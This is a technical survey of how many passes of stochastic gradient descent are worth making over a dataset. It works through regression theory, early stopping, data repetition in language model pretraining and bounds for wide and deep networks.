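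The excess risk is a weighted sum over directions, (1/2) Σ λ_i(w_i − w★_i)². Averaged over the random example, an SGD step multiplies the error in direction i by

`1 − ηλ_i`

Learning direction i therefore takes about 1/(ηλ_i) steps. With a = 4 and η = 0.1, that is 10 steps for wave 1, 100,000 steps for wave 10 and a billion steps for wave 100. One pass over 10,000 examples removes only about 10% of the error in wave 10.

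Larger steps would speed this up, but SGD cannot use them. A step on one example multiplies the prediction error on that example by 1 − η‖x‖². If η is above 2/‖x‖², the error changes sign and grows in magnitude. The large features make up most of ‖x‖², so the directions with large eigenvalues limit the step size for all directions, including those with small eigenvalues.

Slow directions matter only if the target has a component along them. Suppose λ_i(w★_i)² = i^(−b) for some b > 1. This quantity is twice what direction i adds to the excess risk of the model w = 0. A small b means much of the target lies in the high frequencies. For a curve that jumps from one level to another, the wave heights fall roughly like 1/i, so b = 2. Smoother curves have a larger b.

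### The balance at n^(a/b) steps

After T steps, SGD has learned the directions in which ηTλ_i is above about 1. These are the first k, where

`k = (ηT)^(1/a)`

The remaining directions add up to an error of order k^(1−b), called the bias. Noise in the labels causes a second error, the variance. Estimating w_i from n noisy labels gives it a variance of about σ²/(nλ_i), where σ² is the variance of the noise, and the excess risk weights this by λ_i. Each learned direction therefore costs about σ²/n, however small its eigenvalue. With σ = 1, the total error is of order

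`k^(1−b) + k/n`

The two terms are equal at k = n^(1/b), which means ηT = n^(a/b). If a is at most b, then n^(a/b) is at most n, and one pass with a suitable step size is enough. If a is greater than b, one pass is too short even at the largest constant step size SGD can use, and the best run takes about n^(a/b) steps.

Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, proved that this balance gives the right order of the error when a > b, up to logarithmic factors. They assume Gaussian features, a randomly drawn target with exponent b, and SGD that samples with replacement and halves its step size at regular intervals. As long as T is at most about n^(a/b), the error after T steps is of order T^((1−b)/a). One pass over T fresh samples gives an error of the same order, so within this range reusing data reduces the error at the same rate as drawing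 new data.

Take a = 4, b = 2.5 and n = 100,000. Ignoring constants, including the step size:

| Steps T | Passes | Directions learned | Bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 18 | 0.0133 | 0.0002 | 0.0135 |
| 1 million | 10 | 32 | 0.0056 | 0.0003 | 0.0059 |
| 10 million | 100 | 56 | 0.0024 | 0.0006 | 0.0029 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 316 | 0.0002 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |

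The best run makes about 1,000 passes and has an error of order 0.001, compared with 0.013 after one pass. Reaching 0.001 in a single pass would take 100 million examples. The number of steps would be the same, so the extra passes save data and not computation. (*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* measures this saving as an effective reuse rate.)

The table also shows why reusing data does so little harm at first. Reusing the same 100,000 examples does not average out the noise in their labels any further, but after ten passes this noise accounts for only about a twentieth of the error. The rest comes from waves that SGD has not yet learned, and more steps on the same examples reduce it.

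A small model reduces the number of useful passes. Lin, Wu and Bartlett give the model only M random combinations of the features, which adds an error of order M^(1−b). The best number of steps is then the smaller of n^(a/b) and M^a. With M = 50 in the example, this error is about 0.003, and training stops helping after about 6 million steps, or 62 passes.

They also ran simulations with a = 2, b = 1.5 and 1,000 parameters. The theory predicts that the error falls like n^(−0.25) after one pass and like n^(−0.33) after n^(a/b) steps, and the fitted exponents were close to both. They sampled the examples without replacement in every pass, which suggests that the result does not depend on the sampling scheme in the proof.

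### Easy and hard problems

The first proof that one pass can be too few came in 2018. Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2018), in *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems*, described the data with two exponents, α and r. Their capacity condition requires the sum of λ_i^(1/α) to be finite, so a large α means fast decay. Their source condition requires

`Σ λ_i^(1−2r) (w★_i)²`

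to be finite, so a small r allows more of the target to lie in the directions with small eigenvalues.

These exponents translate directly into a and b. With λ_i = i^(−a), the capacity condition holds for every α below a. In the source condition, the i-th term becomes i^(2ra−b), and the sum is finite if b is greater than 2ra + 1. At the edge of both conditions, therefore, α = a and 2rα + 1 = b:

| | In terms of α and r | In terms of a and b | a = 4, b = 2.5 |
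|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | r < (α−1)/(2α) | a > b | 0.1875 < 0.375 |
| Best number of steps | n^(α/(2rα+1)) | n^(a/b) | n^1.6 |
| Excess risk after those steps | n^(−2rα/(2rα+1)) | n^(−(b−1)/b) | n^(−0.6) |
| Excess risk after one pass | n^(−2r) | n^(−(b−1)/a) | n^(−0.375) |

On easy problems, where a is at most b, earlier work had shown that one pass of SGD reaches the statistical rate if it averages its parameters and uses the right step size. On hard problems (the last two rows of the table), Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues run SGD with replacement and parameter averaging, at the constant step size 1/(4R²), where R is the largest length of a feature vector. The best number of passes is then of order n^(a/b − 1). It grows with the size of the training set because more data lets SGD estimate more directions reliably, and each new direction is slower to learn than the last.

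Their proof needs one more condition, which limits how large the features can be in directions with small eigenvalues. An exponent μ between 1/α and 1 measures this, and smaller is better. The number of steps in the table requires μα < 2rα + 1, and they could prove the resulting rate optimal only when μ is also at most 2r. In the best case, μ = 1/α, the tighter condition μ ≤ 2r becomes b ≥ 2. For harder targets, extra passes still improve on the known rate for one pass, but nobody knew the optimal rate.

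Fitting a function of d variables illustrates the condition. If the target has s derivatives and the scaling of the features suits functions with m derivatives, then a = 2m/d and b = 2s/d + 1. The problem is therefore hard if m is greater than s + d/2, which means that the features suit functions much smoother than the target. The optimal rate, n^(−2s/(2s+d)), does not depend on m, but the number of steps, n^(2m/(2s+d)), does. For a curve with one derivative and features suited to two, SGD needs n^(4/3) steps, or about 22 passes over 10,000 examples. With features suited to one derivative, a single pass is enough. The choice of features can therefore create the need for many passes, but choosing them well requires some idea of how smooth the target is.

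Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues tested the step count on artificial curves of this kind, with n between 100 and 1,000. They kept b = 2 and used four values of α. For each n, they found the number of steps with the lowest test error, averaged over 100 repetitions:

| α | Type of problem | Predicted best number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | easy | n |
| 2 | easy, at the boundary | n |
| 2.5 | hard | n^1.25 |
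| 3 | hard | n^1.5 |

The measured growth was very close to the prediction in all four cases. Ignoring constants, the last row corresponds to 10 passes for 100 examples and 32 for 1,000. Shuffling the data before each pass, or cycling through it in a fixed order, gave the same growth.

Their test on real data is less convincing. They fitted a linear least-squares model to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found that the best number of passes increased with the number of examples. They estimated α = 1.7 and r = 0.18 from the data, which makes the problem hard because r is below the boundary of about 0.21. But with these values, the best number of passes should grow only as n^0.055, an increase of 13% for ten times as much data. A small error in either estimate would put MNIST on the easy side of the boundary. The estimates also give b = 1.6, a value that the proof of optimality does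 not cover.

On convex Lipschitz losses, one pass of SGD guarantees an excess risk of LD/sqrt(n), where D is the distance from the starting point to the best model w★. One pass can still do badly on hard least-squares problems because D is infinite. The squared length of w★ is the sum of i^(a−b), which diverges whenever a is greater than b, as it is on every hard problem. In the example with 100,000 measurements, the error after one pass is 0.013, about four times 1/sqrt(n). With a finite number of features, D is finite but can still be large. In the example, it is already about 200 for the first 100 waves.

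### Stopping time as a regulariser

In the table for 100,000 examples, the error rises again after 1,000 passes because SGD starts to fit directions in which the noise outweighs the signal. Stopping early prevents this, much as a penalty does in ridge regression, which minimises the average training loss plus (q/2)‖w‖² for some q > 0. If we ignore the difference between the training set and the population, ridge regression recovers a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + q) of the true weight in direction i. Full-batch GD that starts at zero recovers

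`1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^T`

Suppose the ridge penalty is q = 1/(ηT) and the steps are small. When λ_i = q/100, both methods recover about 1% of the weight. When λ_i = q, ridge regression recovers 50% and GD 63%. When λ_i = 100q, ridge regression recovers 99% and GD nearly all of it. The number of steps therefore acts like an inverse penalty.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, made this precise for GD with infinitesimally small steps. GD's risk at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with q = 1/t, for every t and any set of features. The reverse is not guaranteed. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, proved that ridge regression's risk can exceed GD's by a factor that grows as a power of n, even with the best possible penalty. The last comparison above suggests one reason,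 which is that a penalty strong enough to suppress noisy directions also shrinks the weights in reliable ones.

The number of passes means little without the step size, because the product ηT is what matters. Lin and Rosasco (2016), in *Optimal Rates for Multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Methods*, fixed the step size of SGD at order 1/n and used the number of passes as the regularisation parameter. For easy problems, their exponents give n^(a/b) passes. With a = 2, b = 3 and n = 10,000, that is 464 passes, although one pass with a larger step size and averaging reaches the same rate.

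They also proved that batches do not change the number of passes if the step size grows with the batch. Ignoring constants, the same 464 passes can be any of the following:

| Examples per step | Step size | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 4.64 million |
| 100 | 0.01 | 46,400 |
| 10,000 (full batch) | 1 | 464 |

All three take 4.64 million gradient evaluations, but a parallel computer can finish the last much sooner. For hard problems, Lin and Rosasco's guarantee stops just short of n passes and gives no better rate than one pass. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues overcame this limit with their extra condition on the size of the features, which allows a sharper analysis of both GD and averaged SGD.

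In practice a and b are unknown, so we can't use n^(a/b) to decide when to stop. The usual solution is to set some examples aside and stop when the error on them is lowest. Lin, Camoriano and Rosasco point out that, for smooth convex losses with bounded slopes, this reaches the same rate as choosing the stopping time with full knowledge of the problem. It also requires only one long run, whereas tuning the step size of one-pass SGD requires a separate run for each candidate.

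Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*, analysed a rule that needs no held-out examples. If the noise in the labels has a root-mean-square size of at most δ, then fitting the labels much more closely than δ means fitting noise. Their rule stops SGD at the first step where

`(1/n) Σ (⟨w, x_i⟩ − y_i)² ≤ C²δ²`

for a constant C slightly above 1. The rule uses neither the smoothness of the target nor the decay of the eigenvalues. They proved that the expected number of steps is within a constant factor of the ideal number, and that the mean-square error in w at that point is of the optimal order. Both statements require that no single training example dominates any of the eigenvectors.

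C has to exceed 1 because sampling one example at a time adds its own noise, which keeps the training error above the level GD would reach. The required margin grows with the step size, and any C above 4/3 is enough for the step sizes the theorem allows. In simulations within this range, every run stopped. The median run took less than twice as many steps as GD with the same rule and step size, and its error was at most 1% higher. With C = 1.01 and the largest allowed step size, 98% of runs on one test problem had not stopped after a hundred times the ideal number of steps.

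In practice, the rule requires knowing δ, and computing the training error from scratch would take n predictions at every step. Jahn and colleagues reduce this work by computing all inner products between examples in advance, after which each update of the errors takes time proportional to n. If there are many more examples than parameters, they suggest checking the training error only once per pass.

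The theorem does not cover the hard problems either. It assumes that w★ has finite length, which roughly means that b lies between a + 1 and 2a. One pass with a well-chosen step size would be enough on those problems, so the rule replaces step-size tuning there. Whether it also stops at the right time on a hard problem that takes 1,000 passes remains open.

### GD has lower risk per step, SGD per gradient evaluation

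For least squares, an exact formula relates SGD with replacement to GD. The gradient of the squared loss is a linear function of w. If both methods start at the same point and use the same step size, the average of SGD's parameters over its random draws therefore equals GD's parameters v_t at every step. Since the risk is quadratic, the spread around this average adds to it:

`E[excess risk of w_t] = excess risk of v_t + (1/2) Σ λ_i E(w_(t,i) − v_(t,i))²`

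The expectation is over SGD's draws, with the training set fixed. In *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2022) call the last term the fluctuation error and show that it is always positive when the model has enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly. In this case, SGD is therefore always worse on average than GD after the same number of steps of the same size.

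But a GD step takes n gradient evaluations, while an SGD step takes one. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods on problems with a = b, where every w★_i has the same typical size. GD can take constant-size steps and needs about n of them, or n² gradient evaluations. Their bound for SGD requires smaller steps to limit the fluctuation error, so SGD needs more steps: about n^1.5 if a is at most 2, and n^(2−1/a) if a is larger. For n = 10,000 and a at most 2, that is a million evaluations for SGD and 100 million for GD.

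These figures leave out a factor of (log n)^3.5 for SGD, which is about 2,400 at this sample size and would cancel the saving. Their simulation with 128 examples and 256 parameters is better evidence at practical sizes. SGD took more steps than GD to reach a given risk, but fewer gradient evaluations.

The extra steps also seem to come from the version of SGD they studied, which keeps its step size constant and returns the last parameter vector. Lin, Wu and Bartlett's result, which also covers the case a = b, shows that about n steps are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the step size decays or SGD averages its parameters.

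On hard problems, GD doesn't even take fewer steps than SGD. Slow directions delay both methods equally, so GD also needs about n^(a/b) steps. In the example with a = 4, b = 2.5 and 100,000 examples, both methods take about 100 million steps, which requires 100 million gradient evaluations for SGD and 10 trillion for GD.

Zou and colleagues' formula does not apply when comparing GD with one pass over fresh examples, because the two methods no longer have the same average path. On average, one-pass SGD follows the gradient of the population risk, while GD follows the gradient of the training loss. Wu and colleagues found that either method can do better. If the eigenvalues decay like a power of i, as they do here, GD with the best stopping time is never worse than one-pass SGD by more than a constant factor, and on hard problems it is better by a power of n. They also constructed problems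 with other spectra on which GD is worse by a power of n, even with the best stopping time.

### Why more passes help here

On some nonsmooth convex losses, a second pass at the usual step size raises the excess risk to a constant. This is consistent with a regression problem benefiting from 1,000 passes, because the losses and the safe step sizes differ.

The losses behind that result have corners, where full-length gradients can keep moving the parameters in new directions. With the squared loss, the gradient along a direction with a small eigenvalue is small, because the features along it are small. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues also use a small step size, 1/(4R²). Since the squared loss has β of at most R², this is well below 2/β, the limit up to which steps on the same sample never move two runs further apart on a smooth loss. On a nonsmooth loss, a step size that does not shrink with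 n could be disastrous by the end of the second pass.

Such long training is safe because the eigenvalues decay fast, not just because the loss is smooth. The stability bound for smooth convex losses grows like ηT/n. In the example, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 after 1,000 passes, which is too large to be useful. The error that label noise actually adds is (ηT)^(1/a)/n, or 0.001. The two expressions approach each other as a falls towards 1 and the eigenvalues decay more slowly. Following the general advice for smooth losses and keeping ηT at sqrt(n) would learn only the first four waves and leave the error above 0.1.

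Extra passes also help more on hard regression problems, where one pass leaves most of the learnable directions unlearned, than on convex Lipschitz losses, where one pass already reaches the statistical rate and leaves little to improve. Too many passes still cause overfitting, and in Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues' experiments the test error rose after the best stopping time. But the rise is slow when the eigenvalues decay quickly. In the example, training for a hundred times the best stopping time increases the error from 0.0020 to 0.0034, which is still a quarter of the error after one pass.

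## Repeating a dataset: how much an extra pass is worth, in regression and in language models

On hard regression problems, where the best number of steps is a power of n greater than 1, extra passes over old data lower the error at the same rate as new data. That statement ignores constant factors, so it doesn't tell us whether a second pass is worth 95% of a fresh one or 30%. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* gives a more precise answer for linear regression. Let R(K, n) be the lowest expected excess risk after K passes over n examples, with the best constant step size for that K and n. The effective reuse rate is

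`E(K, n) = n′/n,   where n′ is the smallest sample size with R(1, n′) ≤ R(K, n)`

If four passes over 10,000 examples do as well as one pass over 34,000, the effective reuse rate is 3.4. It would be 4 if repeated examples were as good as new ones, and 1 if they were worthless.

### Strongly convex regression: a ceiling of order log n

Suppose each label is ⟨w★, x⟩ plus noise of variance σ², and x has d features. Let λ_avg and λ_min be the average and smallest eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix. If λ_min is positive, the population loss is strongly convex. For SGD that reshuffles the data before each pass, the theorem states that, for large n,

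`E(K, n) ≈ K                          if K is much smaller than log n`

`E(K, n) ≈ (λ_avg/(4λ_min)) · log n   if K is much larger than log n`

The reason lies in three sources of error. After many passes with step size η, the excess risk is roughly

`C·exp(−2λ_min·ηKn) + ησ²dλ_avg/4 + σ²d/(2n)`

The first term is what SGD still has to learn in its slowest direction, and C depends on the starting point. The second is the noise from updating on one example at a time. The third comes from the label noise in these particular n examples, which moves the minimiser of the training loss away from w★. (In a single pass, the second term already covers all the label noise, and the third is absent.)

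To make the first term negligible, ηKn has to be about log(Kn)/(2λ_min). The second term is then

`(σ²dλ_avg/(8λ_min)) · log(Kn)/(Kn)`

This depends only on the product Kn, so doubling the passes helps as much as doubling the data. More passes allow smaller steps, which average out more of the sampling noise. But more passes don't reduce the third term, which dominates once K is well above log n, and further passes then gain almost nothing.

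Take n = 10,000, d = 10, σ = 1 and λ_avg = 10λ_min. If we ignore the first term and count the third in full from the second pass onwards, the formulas give:

| Passes K | Sampling noise | Label noise | Total | Examples needed for one pass | E(K, n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0115 | 0 | 0.0115 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0033 | 0.0005 | 0.0038 | 34,000 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 | 100,000 | 10 |
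| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 230,000 | 23 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 317,000 | 32 |

With a million examples, the ceiling rises from 32 to 44. The theorem's formula gives 23 and 35 because it replaces log n′ with log n, and the difference disappears only for enormous n. The proof also assumes that K is at most of order n^0.1, which is about 2.5 here if we ignore constants. The table therefore illustrates the mechanism but isn't a guarantee at this sample size. In simulations with 100 features and up to 20 passes, the effective reuse rate for each K grew with log n and then flattened out near K, as predicted.

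The constant step size is a more serious limitation, because it produces the factor log n. If the step size instead shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far, one pass already has an excess risk of order κσ²d/n, where κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. The ceiling is then of order κ and no longer grows with n. Extra passes can still be very valuable when κ is large, but a larger dataset cannot usefully be repeated more times than a smaller one.

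### Rare features make the ceiling a power of n

The growth with n is harder to remove in the paper's other regression cases, which have no label noise. Each example contains a single feature. Feature i turns up with a frequency proportional to i^(−q), for some q > 1, and its squared size is i^(−s). Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a similar power law, known as Zipf's law. The ceiling is now of order

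`n^(s/q)`

A sample of n examples contains roughly the n^(1/q) most common features, and SGD cannot learn a feature that is missing from the sample, however many passes it makes. The rarest features in the sample, whose rank i is about n^(1/q), occur about once per pass. They are also small, so each occurrence removes only about i^(−s) of the error in their weight. Learning them therefore takes about i^s passes, or n^(s/q). Decaying the step size would only slow this down.

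For q = 3.5 and s = 1, the ceiling is of order n^(2/7), or about 14 for 10,000 examples and 52 for a million, ignoring constants. The exponent fitted to simulations was 0.279, close to 2/7 (about 0.286). If the squared size falls only as 1/(log i)^s, the ceiling is of order (log n)^s. So how far a dataset can be repeated depends on its distribution as well as its size.

### The 2023 rule for language models

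A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Here, n usually means the number of distinct tokens, although neighbouring tokens are not independent examples. Most early large models made a single pass over their text, and there was little evidence on how much a second pass would help.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters to find out. The largest made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than the same model after one pass over 178 billion. From their runs, they fitted a rule in which repeated data lose value exponentially:

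`n′ = n·[1 + R(1 − e^(−(K−1)/R))],   with R ≈ 15`

Under this rule, the effective reuse rate is 3.7 for four passes and 10.5 for sixteen, with a ceiling of 16. The rule became the standard reference for repeated data, but it makes the rate depend only on the number of passes, K. According to the regression theory, the rate also depends on the size of the dataset.

*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* tests this on a model with about 0.3 billion parameters. Five runs made 100 passes each over 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 2 billion tokens of web text, and a sixth read 200 billion fresh tokens once for comparison. For up to about five passes, the effective reuse rate stayed close to K. The paper defines the saturation point as the number of passes at which E(K, n)/K first falls below 0.75, and fits it by

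`K ≈ 0.80·log n + 5.21`

with n in billions of tokens. At a billion tokens, this is about five passes. The 2023 rule would put the same point at about eleven, whatever the size of the dataset.

The data support some growth with n, but it is slow: ten times as much text adds fewer than two passes. Five dataset sizes over a tenfold range cannot distinguish a logarithm from a small power of n. These runs kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. In a second experiment the learning rate decayed at the end, as is usual in practice, and the fitted slope was about three times as steep (2.35 instead of 0.80). That fit used only four dataset sizes with four runs each, and the losses for all other numbers of passes were estimated from curves through those runs.

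### Data per parameter

A larger model can memorise more of a given text, so n alone cannot determine how many passes are useful. The most direct measurements so far come from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes, and compared every repeated run with measured one-pass runs of the same model. In a second pass, a token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to one half after about

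`2.7·(T/d)^0.24`

passes, where T is now the total number of tokens processed, including repeats, and d is the number of parameters. This is between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. The 2023 rule would put the half-value point at about 25.

Chai and Xiong also found that the extra loss from repetition, compared with the same amount of fresh data, is close to

`0.0203·z^1.07 bits per byte,   where z = (K − 1)d/n`

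For a model with 300 million parameters, the loss penalty from making four passes is about 0.031 bits per byte on a dataset of 600 million tokens and about 0.003 on one of 6 billion.

This ratio explains why earlier studies seemed to disagree about larger models. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for 127 million parameters to under 4 for 2 billion. When they increased the data in proportion to the model, at 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter, the best number stayed near 4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

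Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) report the opposite trend in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, where larger datasets can be repeated less. They replaced the constant R in the 2023 rule with a function of model size and data per parameter, and their fitted R falls as either increases. For a model with 600 million parameters, going from 2 to 20 distinct tokens per parameter lowers the ceiling on the effective reuse rate from about 11.5 to 5.

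Chai and Xiong suspect that the disagreement comes from the method. Qin and colleagues infer the value of repeated tokens from a fitted loss formula, and where the one-pass curve is flat, an error of a few thousandths of a bit greatly changes the inferred value. When Chai and Xiong inferred values this way from their own runs, the trend with data per parameter disappeared. Their direct comparison is the better evidence, but the training recipes also differed. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay (a small shrinkage of all weights at every step), while Qin and colleagues tuned it. Weight decay limits overfitting, which is worst when data are scarce, so part of the disagreement may come from the recipes rather than the method.

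Developers often repeat only their best data. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, repeated text from one domain up to seven times, filled the rest of a fixed token budget with fresh web text, and kept the number of tokens per parameter constant. The best number of repeats was about five for mathematics and lower for code, Wikipedia and medical text. It rose slightly with model size but hardly changed when they quadrupled the amount of distinct domain text. Because each extra repeat also displaced fresh web text, the best number depends on the value of both kinds of text, so this result doesn't refute the regression theory.

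### Too many passes, and the effect of weight decay

Under the 2023 rule, extra passes can stop helping but never raise the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise in some long runs but chose not to model this, because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent it.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, modelled the harm directly. They treat every repeated token as if it were fresh, and then add a penalty that in its simplest form is

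`P·(K − 1)·d/n`

Chai and Xiong later used the same ratio. The penalty keeps growing with K while the benefit of more tokens shrinks, so the loss eventually rises. The penalty also changes how to spend a fixed amount of computation. With 500 million distinct tokens and the larger of two compute budgets, the 2023 rule gives 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the new rule gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 19.3 for the smaller model and 17.7 for the larger one.

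Increasing weight decay, a form of regularisation, from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. The stronger setting was worse for a single pass, but it let the model benefit from more repetition. With 250 million distinct tokens and the largest compute budget tested on them, the configuration predicted to be best at a weight decay of 0.1 made two passes and reached a perplexity of 23.1. The configuration predicted to be best at 1.0 made six passes and reached 20.3.

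Even stronger weight decay can be best when data are very scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on a dataset of 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. At the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of passes tuned for each. When they tuned weight decay too, the larger model did better. Both models then did best with eight passes and a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting. Models with 150 and 300 million parameters did best with 16 passes. Kim and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that, in the limit of many large models, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result.

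Other studies support the importance of regularisation. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that a weight decay of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting in ordinary language models trained for many passes, and that results improved steadily up to 0.5, the highest value tested. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes, which lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens from 3.88 to 3.42. Also training on randomly masked copies of the text brought a further gain, which they estimate is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct data.

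Splitting the repeated text into different tokens on each pass can also help. Chai and Xiong found that this raised the loss in runs of up to four passes but lowered it by 0.154 bits per byte in runs of sixteen.

The useful number of passes therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the data. Chai and Xiong's figures are for training without weight decay, so they are probably too low for a well-regularised model.

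### What carries over from the theory

The regression theory correctly predicts that early passes are worth nearly as much as fresh data and that later ones add little. It doesn't predict how many passes it takes for the gains to level off in a language model. A language model's loss is not convex in its parameters, and optimisers such as AdamW, unlike the SGD in the theorems, use past gradients to rescale every coordinate of the update.

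The step counts are not comparable either. In the experiments in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, each update averaged over about half a million tokens, so one pass over 200 million tokens took only about 380 updates. Even 100 passes took about 38,000 updates, far fewer than the number of tokens. So we can't use a theorem that requires order n single-example steps to work out how many updates such a model needs.

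The generalisation gap, the difference in loss between text the model has seen and new text, is also an unreliable guide to how well the model does on new text. In one experiment, Chai and Xiong repeated each block of text many times in a row instead of returning to it once per pass. The gap almost disappeared, but the loss on new text rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Reshuffling the blocks within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01.

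Developers therefore have to measure loss on held-out text to find how many passes are worth making. They should compare complete runs, because the learning rate normally decays towards the end of training, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run can have a higher loss than a complete run with the same number of passes. For a large model, Li and colleagues suggest finding the best number of repeats on a smaller model with the same number of tokens per parameter. In their experiments, this method slightly underestimated how much repetition the larger models tolerated.

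## Neural networks: wide networks, and targets that depend on one direction

Nobody has proved how many steps a full-size language model needs to get the full benefit of its data, but theorists can count both steps and samples in two simpler settings. In the first, the network is very wide and behaves almost like linear regression during training, so its step counts resemble those of convex problems. In the second, the target depends on the input only through one unknown direction, which the network has to find. Using each example more than once can greatly reduce the number of examples it needs.

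### Why a very wide network is nearly convex

Lei, Jin and Ying (2022), in *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of m units:

`f_W(x) = Σ_k μ_k σ(⟨w_k, x⟩),   μ_k = 1/sqrt(m) or −1/sqrt(m)`

Training changes the weight vectors w_k, while the output weights μ_k stay fixed. The activation σ is a smooth, bounded function such as tanh, and the loss is half the squared error. This loss is not convex in the weights. Its curvature matrix on one example has two parts:

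`∇f ∇fᵀ + (f − y) ∇²f`

Only the second part can have negative eigenvalues, and it is at most of order |f − y|/sqrt(m) because every second derivative of f contains a factor μ_k. The prediction error |f − y| grows at most linearly with the distance R the weights have moved, so the most negative curvature is of order −(R + 1)/sqrt(m), which is close to zero in a wide network.

The stability proof for smooth convex losses then needs only a small change. A step on the same example can multiply the distance between two runs by about 1 + ηR/sqrt(m) instead of 1. Over T steps, the product of these factors is at most about exp(ηTR/sqrt(m)). The weights move a distance of at most order sqrt(ηT), so the product stays bounded if m is at least of order (ηT)³. An earlier analysis, which covered only full-batch GD, required m to be at least of order (ηT)⁵.

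### Shallow networks: n gradient evaluations for SGD, more for GD

The guarantee also depends on how far the weights must move from their starting point W_0 to approximate the target well. An exponent α between 0 and 1 measures this, as it does for linear predictors without projection. It is defined so that adding a penalty λ‖W − W_0‖² to the population risk raises the lowest achievable value by at most order λ^α. If some best network lies within a bounded distance of W_0, then α = 1.

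For SGD with replacement and T up to order n, the excess risk is at most of order

`(1/(ηT))^α + η`

The second term comes from gradient noise. At T = n, the two terms are equal when η = n^(−α/(1+α)), and the excess risk is then of the same order. GD can use a constant step size, and its bound has ηT/n in place of η. It therefore reaches the same risk after n^(1/(1+α)) steps, or n^((2+α)/(1+α)) gradient evaluations. For n = 10,000, ignoring constants:

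| α | Excess risk | SGD steps and evaluations | GD steps | GD evaluations | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1/2 | 0.046 | 10,000 | 464 | 4.6 million | 100 million |

The counts for α = 1 are the same as for smooth convex losses. If the best network has zero loss, the risk bound improves to n^(−α). SGD still takes order n evaluations and GD takes n², but the required width rises to n³, which is a trillion hidden units when n = 10,000.

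SGD's training loss can rise from one step to the next, so Lei and colleagues bound the average risk over all its steps. For GD, they bound the risk of the final weights.

### Deep networks: fewer evaluations for SGD, at enormous widths

Two papers from June 2026 give similar counts for deep networks. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, cover smooth activations. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, cover the ReLU activation, max(0, u), which has a corner at zero. Both use the linear approximation to the network around its random starting weights:

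`f_W(x) ≈ f_(W_0)(x) + ⟨∇f_(W_0)(x), W − W_0⟩`

The right-hand side is a linear regression model whose features are the gradients of the output at the starting weights. The inner product of these features for two inputs is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and for very wide networks it hardly depends on the random starting weights. The step counts for least-squares regression therefore also apply here if the network is wide enough to make the approximation error smaller than the statistical error.

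As in regression, suppose the i-th eigenvalue is i^(−a) and the part of the target along direction i contributes i^(−b). Both papers require b > a, which restricts them to the easy regression problems. GD and SGD then both reach the minimax rate, n^(−(b−1)/b), up to logarithmic factors. For a = 2, b = 3 and n = 10,000, this rate is about 0.002. The costs, ignoring constants, logarithms, the input dimension and the number of layers, are:

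| | GD | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | n^(a/b) = 464 | n^((a+b−1)/b) = 215,000 |
| Gradient evaluations | 4.6 million | 215,000 |
| Width, smooth activation | n^((4a+b−1)/b), about 2 × 10^13 | n^((5a+b−1)/b) = 10^16 |
| Width, ReLU | n^(3(4a+b−1)/b) = 10^40 | 10^40 |

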